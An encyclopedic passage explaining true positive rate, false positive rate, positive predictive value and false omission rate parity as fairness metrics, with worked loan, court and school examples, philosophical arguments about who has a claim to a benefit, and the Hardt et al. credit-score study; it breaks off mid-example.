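# True positive rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value and false omission rate parity

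## What do the four parity metrics compare?

True positive rate parity, false positive rate parity, positive predictive value parity and false omission rate parity are four statistical standards of fairness for yes-or-no decisions based on predictions. For example, a bank lends to applicants who seem likely to repay, and a judge detains defendants who seem likely to reoffend. Wrong predictions may harm one sex or race more than another. Each standard requires one rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan among those who would repay it, to be the same in every group.

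Much of the present debate goes back to 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that, among defendants who were not later arrested, the tool had rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, responded by comparing positive predictive values, and found that roughly the same proportion of high-risk defendants of each race were later arrested. Both findings hold for COMPAS, as the survey *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) recounts.

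### Decisions, outcomes and groups

D is the decision about a person, and D=1 is the positive decision. Y is the outcome that the decision maker tries to predict, and Y=1 means that it holds for the person. A is the person's group, such as sex or race. For a bank, D=1 can mean granting a loan and Y=1 that the applicant would repay it. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y=1, so if 600 of a group's 1,000 applicants would repay, its base rate is 60%.

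The decision is usually based on a score or an estimated probability that Y=1, calculated from the applicant's file. In the simplest case, everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off gets D=1. Baumann (2025) uses this rule as a general template in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. Many papers write the same formulas with the prediction in place of the decision. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* for keeping the two separate. A bank's decision also depends on factors such as the interest rate, so the same prediction can lead to different decisions, and it is the decision that affects the applicant.

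With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, every person lands in one of four cells:

| | Y=1 (would repay) | Y=0 (would default) |
|---|---|---|
| **D=1 (loan)** | True positive | False positive |
| **D=0 (refusal)** | False negative | True negative |

"Positive" and "negative" refer to the decision, and "true" and "false" refer to whether the decision fits the outcome, so a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. People seem to find it hard to understand, and Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, cite experiments in which readers needed time to understand one. They suggest a simpler approach, which is to ask which people a fairness metric compares across groups and which of their properties should be equal.

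### Two standards and their halves

Independence, also called demographic parity, compares all men with all women and requires that both groups get loans at the same rate, whatever their prospects of repaying. It does not depend on Y.

Now restrict the comparison to people with the same outcome. Some of them got the loan and some did not, so the natural thing to compare is the rate of positive decisions. Separation, also called equalized odds, requires that rate to match across groups both for people with Y=1 and for people with Y=0. For any two groups a and b:

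$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=b), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Alternatively, restrict the comparison to people who received the same decision. Comparing approval rates would now be pointless, since within such a set either everyone has the loan or nobody has. What can still differ is how the people turn out. Sufficiency requires that among people with the same decision, the share with Y=1 is the same in every group:

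$$P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=b), \quad d \in \{0,1\}$$

The formulas for separation and sufficiency each contain two conditions, one for each value of y in separation and of d in sufficiency. Requiring only one condition at a time gives the four parity metrics, as Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) show in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Separation splits into true positive rate (TPR) parity and false positive rate (FPR) parity, and sufficiency splits into positive predictive value (PPV) parity and false omission rate (FOR) parity. Whether to require only one of the two conditions is a moral question that depends on whose unequal treatment counts as unfair.

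| Metric | Rate that must be equal | Other names | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR parity | $P(D=1 \mid Y=1)$ | Equality of opportunity, false negative error rate balance | Equal false negative rates, $P(D=0 \mid Y=1)$ |
| FPR parity | $P(D=1 \mid Y=0)$ | Predictive equality, false positive error rate balance | Equal true negative rates, $P(D=0 \mid Y=0)$ |
| PPV parity | $P(Y=1 \mid D=1)$ | Predictive parity, outcome test | Equal false discovery rates, $P(Y=0 \mid D=1)$ |
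| FOR parity | $P(Y=1 \mid D=0)$ | Negative predictive parity | Equal negative predictive values, $P(Y=0 \mid D=0)$ |

The last column follows because the two rates in each row add up to one. If 80% of the reliable applicants in each group get a loan, then 20% do not, and it makes no difference which figure one reports. Software often reports the complement. *FAIRMETRICS* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes an R package that lists equal opportunity as a comparison of false negative rates and compares negative predictive values instead of false omission rates.

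Papers don't always use the names in the table the same way. "Predictive parity" usually means PPV parity alone, but *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses it as a synonym for the whole of sufficiency. The same paper gives "group-calibration" as another synonym, which can lead readers to confuse calibration with PPV parity. If a score is calibrated, seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 should have Y=1. PPV averages over everyone above the cut-off, whether they scored 0.7 or 0.95. Two groups can therefore both have perfectly calibrated scores and still differ in PPV, if one group's approved members score just above the cut-off and the other's score far above it.

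*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* also links each way of restricting the comparison to a point of view. Grouping people by outcome fits the perspective of those being judged, who want the same treatment as others who are really like them. Grouping them by decision fits the perspective of the decision maker, who knows only the prediction when deciding. This distinction is a useful starting point but a rough one, since an applicant whom the bank has turned down may care a lot about how many other rejected applicants would have repaid.

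### The same errors against different denominators

There are only two kinds of error, false negatives and false positives, but each belongs to two different sets of people. A false negative is a person with Y=1 and also a person with D=0, so one can count false negatives as a share of either set. False positives work the same way. The four metrics fill the resulting grid:

| | As a share of people with the same outcome | As a share of people with the same decision |
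|---|---|---|
| **False negatives** | Of everyone with Y=1: false negative rate (TPR parity) | Of everyone with D=0: false omission rate (FOR parity) |
| **False positives** | Of everyone with Y=0: false positive rate (FPR parity) | Of everyone with D=1: false discovery rate (PPV parity) |

An invented example shows how much the denominator matters. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, and we also know which of the refused applicants would have repaid. A real bank could not know this.

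| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (loan, would repay) | 480 | 240 |
| False negatives (refused, would repay) | 120 | 60 |
| False positives (loan, would default) | 160 | 80 |
| True negatives (refused, would default) | 240 | 620 |
| Base rate | 60% | 30% |
| TPR | 480 / 600 = 80% | 240 / 300 = 80% |
| PPV | 480 / 640 = 75% | 240 / 320 = 75% |
| FPR | 160 / 400 = 40% | 80 / 700 = 11.4% |
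| FOR | 120 / 360 = 33.3% | 60 / 680 = 8.8% |

The bank meets TPR parity and PPV parity exactly. In both groups, an applicant who would repay has a four in five chance of getting a loan, and three quarters of the loans are repaid. The bank fails FPR parity because an applicant who would default is more than three times as likely to get a loan in Group 1 as in Group 2. It also fails FOR parity because one in three of the applicants it refuses in Group 1 would have repaid, compared with fewer than one in eleven in Group 2.

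The bank refuses 120 reliable applicants in Group 1 and 60 in Group 2. These false negatives make up 20% of reliable applicants in both groups, so by this measure the bank does not wrong reliable applicants from Group 1 more than those from Group 2. As a share of refusals, however, they are nearly four times as common in Group 1. Both calculations count the same errors but divide them by different totals.

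Group 2 has half as many true positives, false positives and false negatives as Group 1, and the rest of its members are true negatives. TPR uses only true positives and false negatives, and PPV uses only true positives and false positives, so adding true negatives changes neither rate. FPR and FOR have true negatives in their denominators, so both fall as the number of true negatives grows. In general, each metric depends on only two of the four cells. The pairing in this example results from the chosen numbers, and how far the four metrics can agree when base rates differ is a separate question.

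In real data, separation can fail while the predictive values look similar across groups. Smith and colleagues illustrate their package with a model that predicts death within 28 days for hospital patients with respiratory failure. If we treat the prediction as D, the model missed 38% of the deaths among women and 62% of those among men. It raised a false alarm for 8% of the women who survived and 3% of the men. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance, so both halves of separation fail. The predictive values look much closer, with a PPV of 62% for women and 66% for men, and a negative predictive value of 92% for women and 90% for men. For the PPV this is weak evidence of parity, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points higher for men to 13 points higher for women.

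### How coding changes the names

The formulas don't specify whether D=1 is the decision people want or whether Y=1 reflects well on them. Both are true in the loan example, but usually neither is true in court. For example, *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) uses D=1 for detention and Y=1 for a defendant who would reoffend after release.

This changes which metric answers which question. TPR parity for loans protects people who would repay, and requires that they get the good decision equally often in every group. The corresponding people in court are those who would not reoffend, and they have Y=0. The requirement that they go free equally often is the same as the requirement that judges detain them equally often, and that is FPR parity. To check this, recode the court case so that it looks like the loan case, with D′ = 1 − D for release and Y′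 = 1 − Y for not reoffending. Then

$$P(D'=1 \mid Y'=1) = P(D=0 \mid Y=0) = 1 - P(D=1 \mid Y=0)$$

The left-hand side is a true positive rate under the new code, and the right-hand side is one minus the false positive rate under the old one. If either is equal across groups, so is the other. The same substitution turns PPV parity into FOR parity:

| What should be equal across groups | Loans (D=1 loan, Y=1 repays) | Detention (D=1 detained, Y=1 reoffends) |
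|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good decision for people who would repay, or not reoffend | TPR parity | FPR parity |
| Chance of the good decision for people who would default, or reoffend | FPR parity | TPR parity |
| Outcomes among people who get the good decision | PPV parity | FOR parity |
| Outcomes among people who get the bad decision | FOR parity | PPV parity |

Reversing only the outcome code swaps TPR parity with FPR parity and leaves PPV and FOR parity unchanged. Reversing only the decision code swaps PPV parity with FOR parity and leaves TPR and FPR parity unchanged. Separation requires both TPR and FPR parity, and sufficiency requires both PPV and FOR parity, so no recoding affects either criterion.

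Confusion over this is common, even among specialists. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn of it in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. They note that lenders often predict default and so treat the bad outcome as the "positive" one, which inverts the meaning of false positives and false negatives. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced TPR parity under the name "equal opportunity" and tied it to Y=1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan. But earlier in the same paper, their example of Y is defaulting on a loan, and applying the formula with that coding would equalise the approval rates of defaulters. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* assigns D=0 to a refused loan but illustrates the condition on D=0 with applicants who got one.

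The meaning of a metric's name therefore depends on what the ones and zeros stand for. Hardt and colleagues intended "equality of opportunity" to mean that people with a creditable outcome get the good decision equally often. With that meaning, its formula in the detention case is the one for FPR parity.

### Two senses of "relaxation"

Researchers call each of the four parity metrics a relaxation of separation or sufficiency because it keeps one of the standard's two conditions and drops the other. They also use "relaxation" for keeping both conditions but accepting rates that are only roughly equal. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, make the same distinction between "non-continuous" relaxations, such as equal opportunity, and continuous ones, which measure how far a system departs from the full standard.

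Neither kind implies the other. The invented bank satisfies TPR parity to the last applicant, yet its false positive rates lie almost 29 points apart, because omission puts no limit at all on the condition that it drops. A bank with true positive rates of 80% and 78% and false positive rates of 20% and 21% comes close to full separation while strictly meeting neither half. The two can also be combined. Baumann and Heitz take FPR parity, already half a standard, and soften it further by requiring that the lower group's rate be at least some fraction γ of the higher group's:

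$$\min\left(\frac{FPR_a}{FPR_b}, \frac{FPR_b}{FPR_a}\right) \ge \gamma$$

Setting γ to 1 requires full parity, and setting it to 0 removes the requirement. For the invented bank, the ratio is 11.4 to 40, or about 0.29.

The best-known tolerance is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, under which the lowest group selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest. The rule compares overall selection rates, so it relates to independence, but people also use the 80% figure for other metrics. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely used Python library Fairlearn, argues that the rule is not valid outside US federal employment law, and that even there a violation is only initial evidence of discrimination.

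Whether two rates fall within a tolerance can also depend on whether it is applied to their difference or their ratio. In the hospital data, the false positive rates of 8% for women and 3% for men differ by only five percentage points, but the women's rate is 2.67 times the men's. Replacing a rate with its complement preserves exact parity and the size of any difference between groups, but not the ratio. The negative predictive values of 92% and 90% have a ratio of about 0.98, which looks close to parity, while the corresponding false omission rates of 8% and 10% have a ratio of 0.8.

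## How does a judgement about who has a claim lead to one of the four?

Whether to keep one half of separation or sufficiency and drop the other is a moral question that can't be answered from the formulas. Suppose a teacher grades 606 exam papers, half by Buddhist students and half by Muslim students, and each paper deserves either an A or a B. In both groups, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs the teacher gives are correct, so PPV parity and FOR parity hold exactly. Yet 200 of the 201 Muslim students who wrote A papers get an A, compared with only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students who did. TPR parity and FPR parity both fail, with the rates differing between the groups by almost as much as possible. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, use this example to argue that no statistic is enough by itself to determine whether the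 teacher is unfair. One also needs a view about what the students stand to gain and what entitles them to it.

Their principle, fair equality of chances, turns a judgement about who has a claim into a statistical requirement. The principle can yield full separation or full sufficiency. Baumann and Heitz extended it to yield each of the four parities, which are each half of one of these criteria.

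### Fair equality of chances

The principle applies to procedures that aim at a just result and sometimes miss it. For example, a criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but sometimes fails. The principle doesn't apply to elections, because nobody can say in advance which winner would be the just one. Loi and colleagues use "just" for results and "fair" for procedures. Every wrongful conviction is unjust, but a court that convicts some innocent people can still be fair. It becomes unfair if its mistakes tend to fall on one group more than another.

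The benefit, U, is what people gain or lose through the procedure, so it can be negative. The justifier, J, is whatever makes an unequal share of the benefit just, which could be need, desert or responsibility. The principle doesn't specify J, so it has to come from a theory of justice. For example, luck egalitarians hold that people who make similar choices should have similar prospects, and *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) therefore uses the choices for which people are responsible as the justifier.

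The groups, A, must be socially salient, which means that membership affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life. Race and sex qualify, but being born on an odd-numbered day does not. Everything else that affects U without being part of J counts as luck. If a court acquits innocent defendants born on odd days more often than those born on even days, the difference is luck, and it is unjust to the people it harms. But the court can still be fair, provided that luck is neutral, i.e. that it favours no socially salient group among people with equal claims. Formally, for any two groups a and b and every value j of the justifier:

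$$E(U \mid J=j, A=a) = E(U \mid J=j, A=b)$$

Here E stands for the expected value, which is the average benefit among people in that group with that value of J. People with different values of J may fare differently, but people with the same value must fare equally well on average in every group. (The equals sign is a choice too. One could instead try to make the worst-off group's average as high as possible, an option that the paper mentions but doesn't develop.)

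A lottery satisfies this principle whatever the justifier is, because everyone has the same chance of winning, even though many winners will have no claim to the prize. The procedure that makes the fewest mistakes can still violate the principle if its mistakes are concentrated in one group.

Loi and colleagues present the principle as a necessary but not sufficient condition of fairness. It only covers how benefits end up distributed among people with equal claims. Fairness may also have requirements that have nothing to do with results, such as giving everyone an equal say in a democratic decision, and Loi and colleagues see no way to rule these out in advance.

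Loi and colleagues argue for the principle directly by appealing to intuition. If courts convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, this seems unfair, at least until someone shows that other considerations outweigh it. They think the intuition holds even if race doesn't cause the difference, as long as its cause is robustly correlated with race. Suppose that a grader is bad at judging young students' papers, and that the students of one religion tend to be younger. Loi and colleagues think the grader treats the religious groups unfairly, provided that the link between age and religion is a stable fact about the society. Some philosophers disagree.

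This is probably the most contestable part of the principle, and Loi has since co-written a paper that gives causes a larger role, *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024). They start from the objection that error rates can differ between groups even when the algorithm treats no individual unfairly. The principle they defend for allocating the risk of misclassification depends on causal relations as well as frequencies.

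### Separation and sufficiency as special cases

To get a fairness metric from the principle, one has to fill in U and J. Suppose that the decision itself is the benefit and that the outcome determines who has a claim to it, so U=D and J=Y. Substituting these gives

$$E(D \mid Y=y, A=a) = E(D \mid Y=y, A=b), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

D is always 0 or 1, so its average is just the share of people with D=1. If four applicants out of ten get a loan, the average of D is 0.4. We can therefore replace each expected value with a probability:

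$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=b), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

This is separation. Now swap the roles, so that the outcome is the benefit and the decision determines who has a claim to it. With U=Y and J=D, the same two steps give

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=b), \quad d \in \{0,1\}$$

which is sufficiency. It is far from obvious that a decision can give anyone a claim, and Hertweck and Heitz regard sufficiency as appropriate only if people justly have different expectations of Y depending on the decision about them.

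The natural reading of the exam example is that a good grade is the benefit and a good paper earns it. This combination leads to separation, so the teacher is unfair to the Buddhist students even though the grades are equally reliable.

Loi and colleagues also apply the principle to a city that pays cash assistance to keep children in school. They assume that ideally the money would go to every child who would otherwise leave school early and to nobody else. The money is the benefit and leaving school early is the justifier, so separation follows. It requires that children who would leave early are equally likely to get the money whatever their race, and that the same is true of children who don't need the money and would get it only by mistake.

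That second requirement is a bit odd. The city didn't set up the programme for these children, and someone could reasonably think that nobody has a grievance about how its mistaken payments are distributed.

### Restricting the principle to relevant values

Baumann and Heitz make room for this view. Their extended principle requires equality only at those values of J that are morally relevant, which they write as j\*:

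$$E(U \mid J=j^*, A=a) = E(U \mid J=j^*, A=b)$$

Differences in how groups fare at values of J other than j\* do not count as unfair. Each of the four metrics follows from a particular choice of U, J and j\*.

If the decision is the benefit, the outcome is the justifier and only people with Y=1 are relevant, the result is TPR parity:

$$E(D \mid Y=1, A=a) = E(D \mid Y=1, A=b) \iff P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

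With the same benefit and justifier but only Y=0 relevant, it is FPR parity:

$$E(D \mid Y=0, A=a) = E(D \mid Y=0, A=b) \iff P(D=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=0, A=b)$$

If the outcome is the benefit, the decision is the justifier and only people with D=1 are relevant, it is PPV parity:

$$E(Y \mid D=1, A=a) = E(Y \mid D=1, A=b) \iff P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A=b)$$

And if only people with D=0 are relevant, it is FOR parity:

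$$E(Y \mid D=0, A=a) = E(Y \mid D=0, A=b) \iff P(Y=1 \mid D=0, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid D=0, A=b)$$

When D=1 is a harm, as in the detention case, the benefit is 1 − D. In that case, Baumann and Heitz take Y as the justifier and treat only defendants who would not reoffend as relevant, which again gives FPR parity.

Baumann and Heitz describe in a footnote another way to reach one half of separation, without declaring anyone irrelevant. If people with Y=0 are equally well off whichever decision they get, their expected benefit is the same in every group, and the original principle holds for them automatically. FPR parity is then superfluous, which leaves only the TPR parity half of separation. For example, if a scholarship pays out only on graduation, applicants who would never graduate receive nothing either way, so it makes no difference to them how often the committee picks people like them.

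### What people gain and lose

Setting U equal to D or Y is a crude way to describe what a decision does to someone. A loan may help a borrower who repays it and ruin one who defaults. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, therefore give each of the four combinations of decision and outcome its own utility. They write w₁₀ for the utility of a person with D=1 and Y=0, and so on, with the decision first. A person's benefit is then

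$$U = w_{11}DY + w_{10}D(1-Y) + w_{01}(1-D)Y + w_{00}(1-D)(1-Y)$$

For any individual, three of the four terms are zero. Each metric now follows from a much weaker assumption about U, namely that two particular utilities differ and that neither depends on the person's group:

| Metric | J | Relevant value | Must differ | What this means for loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR parity | Y | 1 | w₁₁ and w₀₁ | Getting the loan matters to applicants who would repay |
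| FPR parity | Y | 0 | w₁₀ and w₀₀ | Getting the loan matters to applicants who would default |
| PPV parity | D | 1 | w₁₁ and w₁₀ | Borrowers who repay fare differently from those who default |
| FOR parity | D | 0 | w₀₁ and w₀₀ | Refused applicants who would have repaid fare differently from other refused applicants |

The proof for TPR parity is short. Among people with Y=1, the formula for U reduces to

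$$U = w_{01} + (w_{11} - w_{01})D$$

Averaging over the people with Y=1 in group a gives

$$E(U \mid Y=1, A=a) = w_{01} + (w_{11} - w_{01}) \, P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$$

Write the same line for group b and subtract it. The w₀₁ terms cancel because they don't depend on the group, which leaves

$$E(U \mid Y=1, A=a) - E(U \mid Y=1, A=b) = (w_{11} - w_{01})(TPR_a - TPR_b)$$

Since w₁₁ and w₀₁ differ, the right-hand side is zero exactly when the true positive rates are equal. If the two utilities were the same, the right-hand side would always be zero, which is the case of indifference. The other three proofs work the same way.

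In the last equation, the gap in expected benefit is the gap in the rate multiplied by what is at stake for each person, so a violation matters more when the stakes are higher. A five-point gap in true positive rates is much more unfair when the decision is about a kidney transplant than when it is about a discount.

Suppose that a loan is worth 2 to an applicant who repays it and −1 to one who defaults, and that refusal is worth 0 to everyone. For the bank from the earlier example, which refused one in five reliable applicants in each group, the expected benefits are:

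| People compared | Rates in Groups 1 and 2 | Expected benefit, Group 1 | Expected benefit, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y=1) | TPR 80% and 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Would default (Y=0) | FPR 40% and 11.4% | −0.4 | −0.11 |
| Got the loan (D=1) | PPV 75% and 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Refused (D=0) | FOR 33.3% and 8.8% | 0 | 0 |

Applicants who would default get loans far more often in Group 1 than in Group 2, and these loans make them worse off. If loans benefited everyone who got them, the same false positive rates would favour Group 1. FPR parity is violated either way, but which group has a complaint depends on the utilities. In the last row, the false omission rates differ by a factor of nearly four, but refused applicants fare equally well in both groups, so these utilities give no reason to require FOR parity. They are compatible with any of the other three metrics, and the choice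 among those depends on J and on which of its values are relevant.

The condition that utilities don't depend on the group is strong. If Group 2 has fewer other lenders, a loan might be worth 3 to its reliable applicants and only 2 to those in Group 1. With true positive rates of 80% in both groups, the expected benefit is 2.4 for reliable applicants in Group 2 and 1.6 for those in Group 1, so fair equality of chances fails even though TPR parity holds. Baumann and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's argument that the same resources don't give everyone the same real options, and they suggest using separate utilities for each group where this matters.

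### Is irrelevance a finding or a stipulation?

The mathematics is sound, so the weak point is the claim that some value of J is irrelevant. A few things could support that claim.

Indifference could, and it is a factual claim that one can check, but it will rarely be true. People who default on a loan have had the use of the money, but they also have a debt and a damaged credit record. It would be a coincidence if these cancelled out exactly. Baumann and Heitz note that a loan to someone who can't repay it may harm that person, and that TPR parity would be the wrong metric for anyone who thinks fairness includes distributing this harm equally.

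Another possible reason is that people with Y=0 have no claim to the benefit. Baumann and Heitz rely on this in their loan example, where only applicants who would repay deserve a loan. However, choosing J=Y already takes this into account. The lack of a claim explains why a bank may treat people who would repay better than people who would default, but not why it may treat defaulters from one group better than defaulters from another, since their claims are equally weak. Justifying that requires the further premise that fairness is owed only to people who have a claim.

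That premise is doubtful. If traffic police let white speeding drivers off with a warning more often than Black ones, that seems unfair, even though none of these drivers has a claim to be let off. The police are choosing to be lenient, whereas a bank that lends to a future defaulter is making an honest mistake. But someone who accepts fair equality of chances can't easily use this difference to limit it, because under that principle, honest mistakes are unfair when they favour a group, whether or not anyone intended it.

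A third reason is priority. In the detention case, Baumann and Heitz argue that the dominant issue is the harm of jailing people who pose no danger, and they conclude that differences in how often judges release people who go on to reoffend are morally irrelevant. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If one unfairness matters much more than another, that is a reason to give the other little weight rather than none. It may still be sensible to require only FPR parity, for example if meeting both conditions would have serious drawbacks, but then the argument rests on those drawbacks, and the dropped condition still has some moral force.

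Outside cases of real indifference, irrelevance is a stipulation. The extended principle applies whenever someone deems a value irrelevant, and Baumann and Heitz give no test for when this is correct. Baumann and colleagues say only that not every value need be relevant, and Baumann repeated this almost word for word in 2025. But the method isn't meant to settle moral disputes. Baumann and Heitz expect people in open societies to disagree about such judgements and want to make them explicit. The derivation makes explicit that anyone who chooses TPR parity has to defend two claims, that Y is the justifier and that inequality among people with Y=0 doesn't matter.

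### Group averages and individual chances

The philosopher John Broome has a stricter idea of fair chances. When people have equally strong claims to something that cannot be shared equally, he thinks fairness requires giving each of them the same chance of getting it, as a lottery does. Sune Holm has argued that metrics such as TPR parity apply this idea. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), reply that they do not, because Broome requires equal chances for each individual and the metrics only fix ratios in a population.

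Suppose each group has 100 applicants who would repay, 80 salaried and 20 self-employed, and the bank approves only applicants with a salary. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups. But although all of these applicants would repay, each one's chance of a loan is either 100% or zero, depending on whether they have a salary.

This seems to be an objection to fair equality of chances too, because that principle also compares averages. Loi and colleagues accept that their principle falls short of Broome's standard but argue that his standard is wrong for this purpose. Most algorithms always give the same decision for the same file, so Broome's view is unlikely to connect the metrics in use with common intuitions about fairness. The bank also can't hold a lottery among just the applicants who would repay, because it doesn't know who they are. If every kind of file includes some of these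 applicants, the bank can give everyone who would repay the same individual chance only by ignoring the files and giving every applicant the same chance.

Loi and colleagues consider the chance that a generic member of a group has, where we know only the person's group and value of J. The self-employed aren't socially salient in the relevant sense, so their bad luck is unjust but doesn't make the bank unfair.

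I think this reply works, but it has a price.

It means that none of the four metrics can support an individual's complaint of bad treatment, and it assumes that inequality between socially salient groups matters in itself. Loi and colleagues support that assumption with intuitions about cases and don't try to derive it from a more basic principle. Castro (2024), in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, has since tried to restore the link to Broome by treating fairness as counterfactual rather than purely statistical.

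### More than two outcomes

So far we have assumed two decisions and two outcomes. But a hospital may sort patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases, and a lender may offer several grades of credit. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, argue that separation extends easily to such cases, while TPR parity and FPR parity do not.

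They instead distinguish two conditions. Diagonal equality requires that, within each true class, people in every group are equally likely to be classified correctly. Off-diagonal equality requires that each specific error, such as classifying an emergency as routine, is equally likely in every group. When off-diagonal equality holds exactly, it implies diagonal equality. The shares of patients in a true class who get each classification add up to one, so if all the error rates match across groups, the rate of correct classifications must match too. For sufficiency, they propose multi-class predictive parity, under which each classification is equally reliable in every group.

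With only two classes, diagonal equality requires equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, which is full separation. Multi-class predictive parity likewise becomes full sufficiency, which Grazioso and colleagues point out is stricter than the usual binary predictive parity. These extensions treat every class alike, whereas each of the four metrics comes from singling out one value as relevant.

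A common shortcut is to merge all classes but one and apply the binary metrics. Grazioso and colleagues tested this on data about students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated, with groups defined by gender and international status. The largest gap between groups in the reliability of a classification was 0.63 across the three classes, but 0.38 when they scored the same model's predictions only as "dropout" against the rest. Part of this difference arises because the multi-class figure is the largest gap for any class, so the figure for a single class can't exceed it. But merging can exaggerate a disparity too. The gap in overall accuracy was 0.24 for the three-class model and 0.40 for a model trained to separate "enrolled" from the rest.

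The extended principle doesn't need the shortcut, because J can take any number of values and one can still pick out the relevant ones. A hospital could decide that only the treatment of true emergencies raises a question of fairness. But equal expected benefit is no longer equivalent to equal rates. Suppose an emergency patient gets a benefit of 1 from being classified as an emergency, 0.5 as urgent and 0 as routine. In one group, the hospital classifies 60% of emergencies correctly and the other 40% as urgent. In another, it classifies 80% correctly and 20% as routine. The expected benefit is 0.8 in both groups, so the principle holds, even though the hospital sends one in five emergency patients in the second group to the routine queue and none in the first.

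## When should people with a claim to a benefit have equal chances of getting it?

TPR parity requires that people with Y=1 get D=1 equally often in every group. It suits decisions where D=1 is something people want and Y=1 is what entitles them to it. When Hardt and colleagues introduced it, they explained in only a few lines why they looked only at Y=1, saying that people who pay back their loans should have an equal opportunity of getting one in the first place. They offer the condition as a weaker version of separation that is still interesting and usually reduces the decision maker's utility less. They don't argue that the treatment of defaulters is morally unimportant.

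They spend more effort arguing against demographic parity. A bank could meet that standard by lending to the same share of applicants in each group, but choosing reliable applicants in one group and unreliable applicants in the other. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would violate it whenever the groups' repayment rates differ. TPR parity has neither problem. A bank that picks unreliable applicants in one group will have a low true positive rate there, and a bank that predicts perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% in every group.

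### The credit-score case study

To see what the requirement might cost a lender, Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into Asian, Black, Hispanic and white groups. A person counted as a defaulter if they failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. Hardt and colleagues assumed that the lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a common cut-off for prime loans. Such a lender loses about 4.6 times (82/18) as much on a loan to a defaulter as it earns on a loan to a reliable borrower.

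Hardt and colleagues then calculated the most profitable cut-offs under five rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group gets its most profitable cut-off | 100% |
| Race-blind | The same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| TPR parity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Separation | The same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
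| Demographic parity | The same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under the race-blind rule. TPR parity removes this gap at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs.

Separation costs the lender more than twice as much as TPR parity because the scores predict default less accurately for minorities. Under separation, the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults are hardest to predict. TPR parity lets it use its better information about white applicants to turn away more white defaulters. Minority defaulters then get loans more easily than white defaulters, because a cut-off low enough to accept the same share of minority applicants who would repay also accepts more who would default.

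Hardt and colleagues think this gives the lender the right incentive. A lender that only maximises profit may not bother to work out which members of a small group are reliable. Under TPR parity, its poor predictions lower its profit, and it can reduce the loss by improving them.

The percentages are illustrations, not estimates of what real lenders would lose. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome because a high default rate makes the difference between TPR parity and separation easier to see. At the same cut-off, the chance of default on a single new loan was only about 2%.

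They also show that a gap in true positive rates isn't enough to identify its cause. In one hypothetical world, the most accurate score combines a person's financial record with their race, or with a stand-in such as the language they speak at home, which looks like profiling. In another, the most accurate score is income, which determines repayment and differs by race. They choose the numbers so that the joint statistics of score, repayment and race are the same in both worlds, which makes any gap in true positive rates the same too. They therefore treat a gap as grounds for further investigation, because comparing the rates can't prove that a score is fair or unfair.

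### Children who would stay in school anyway

In the example of the city that pays cash assistance to keep children in school, Y=1 means that a child would leave early without the assistance. Like separation, TPR parity requires that these children have the same chance of getting assistance in every group. Unlike separation, it allows the rate of mistaken payments to children who would stay anyway to differ between groups.

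Here is an invented example in which the city meets separation in full. It reaches 75% of the children who would leave and mistakenly pays 20% of those who would stay:

| | 1,000 Black children | 1,000 white children |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave, get the money | 300 | 150 |
| Would leave, get nothing | 100 | 50 |
| Would stay, get the money | 120 | 160 |
| Would stay, get nothing | 480 | 640 |

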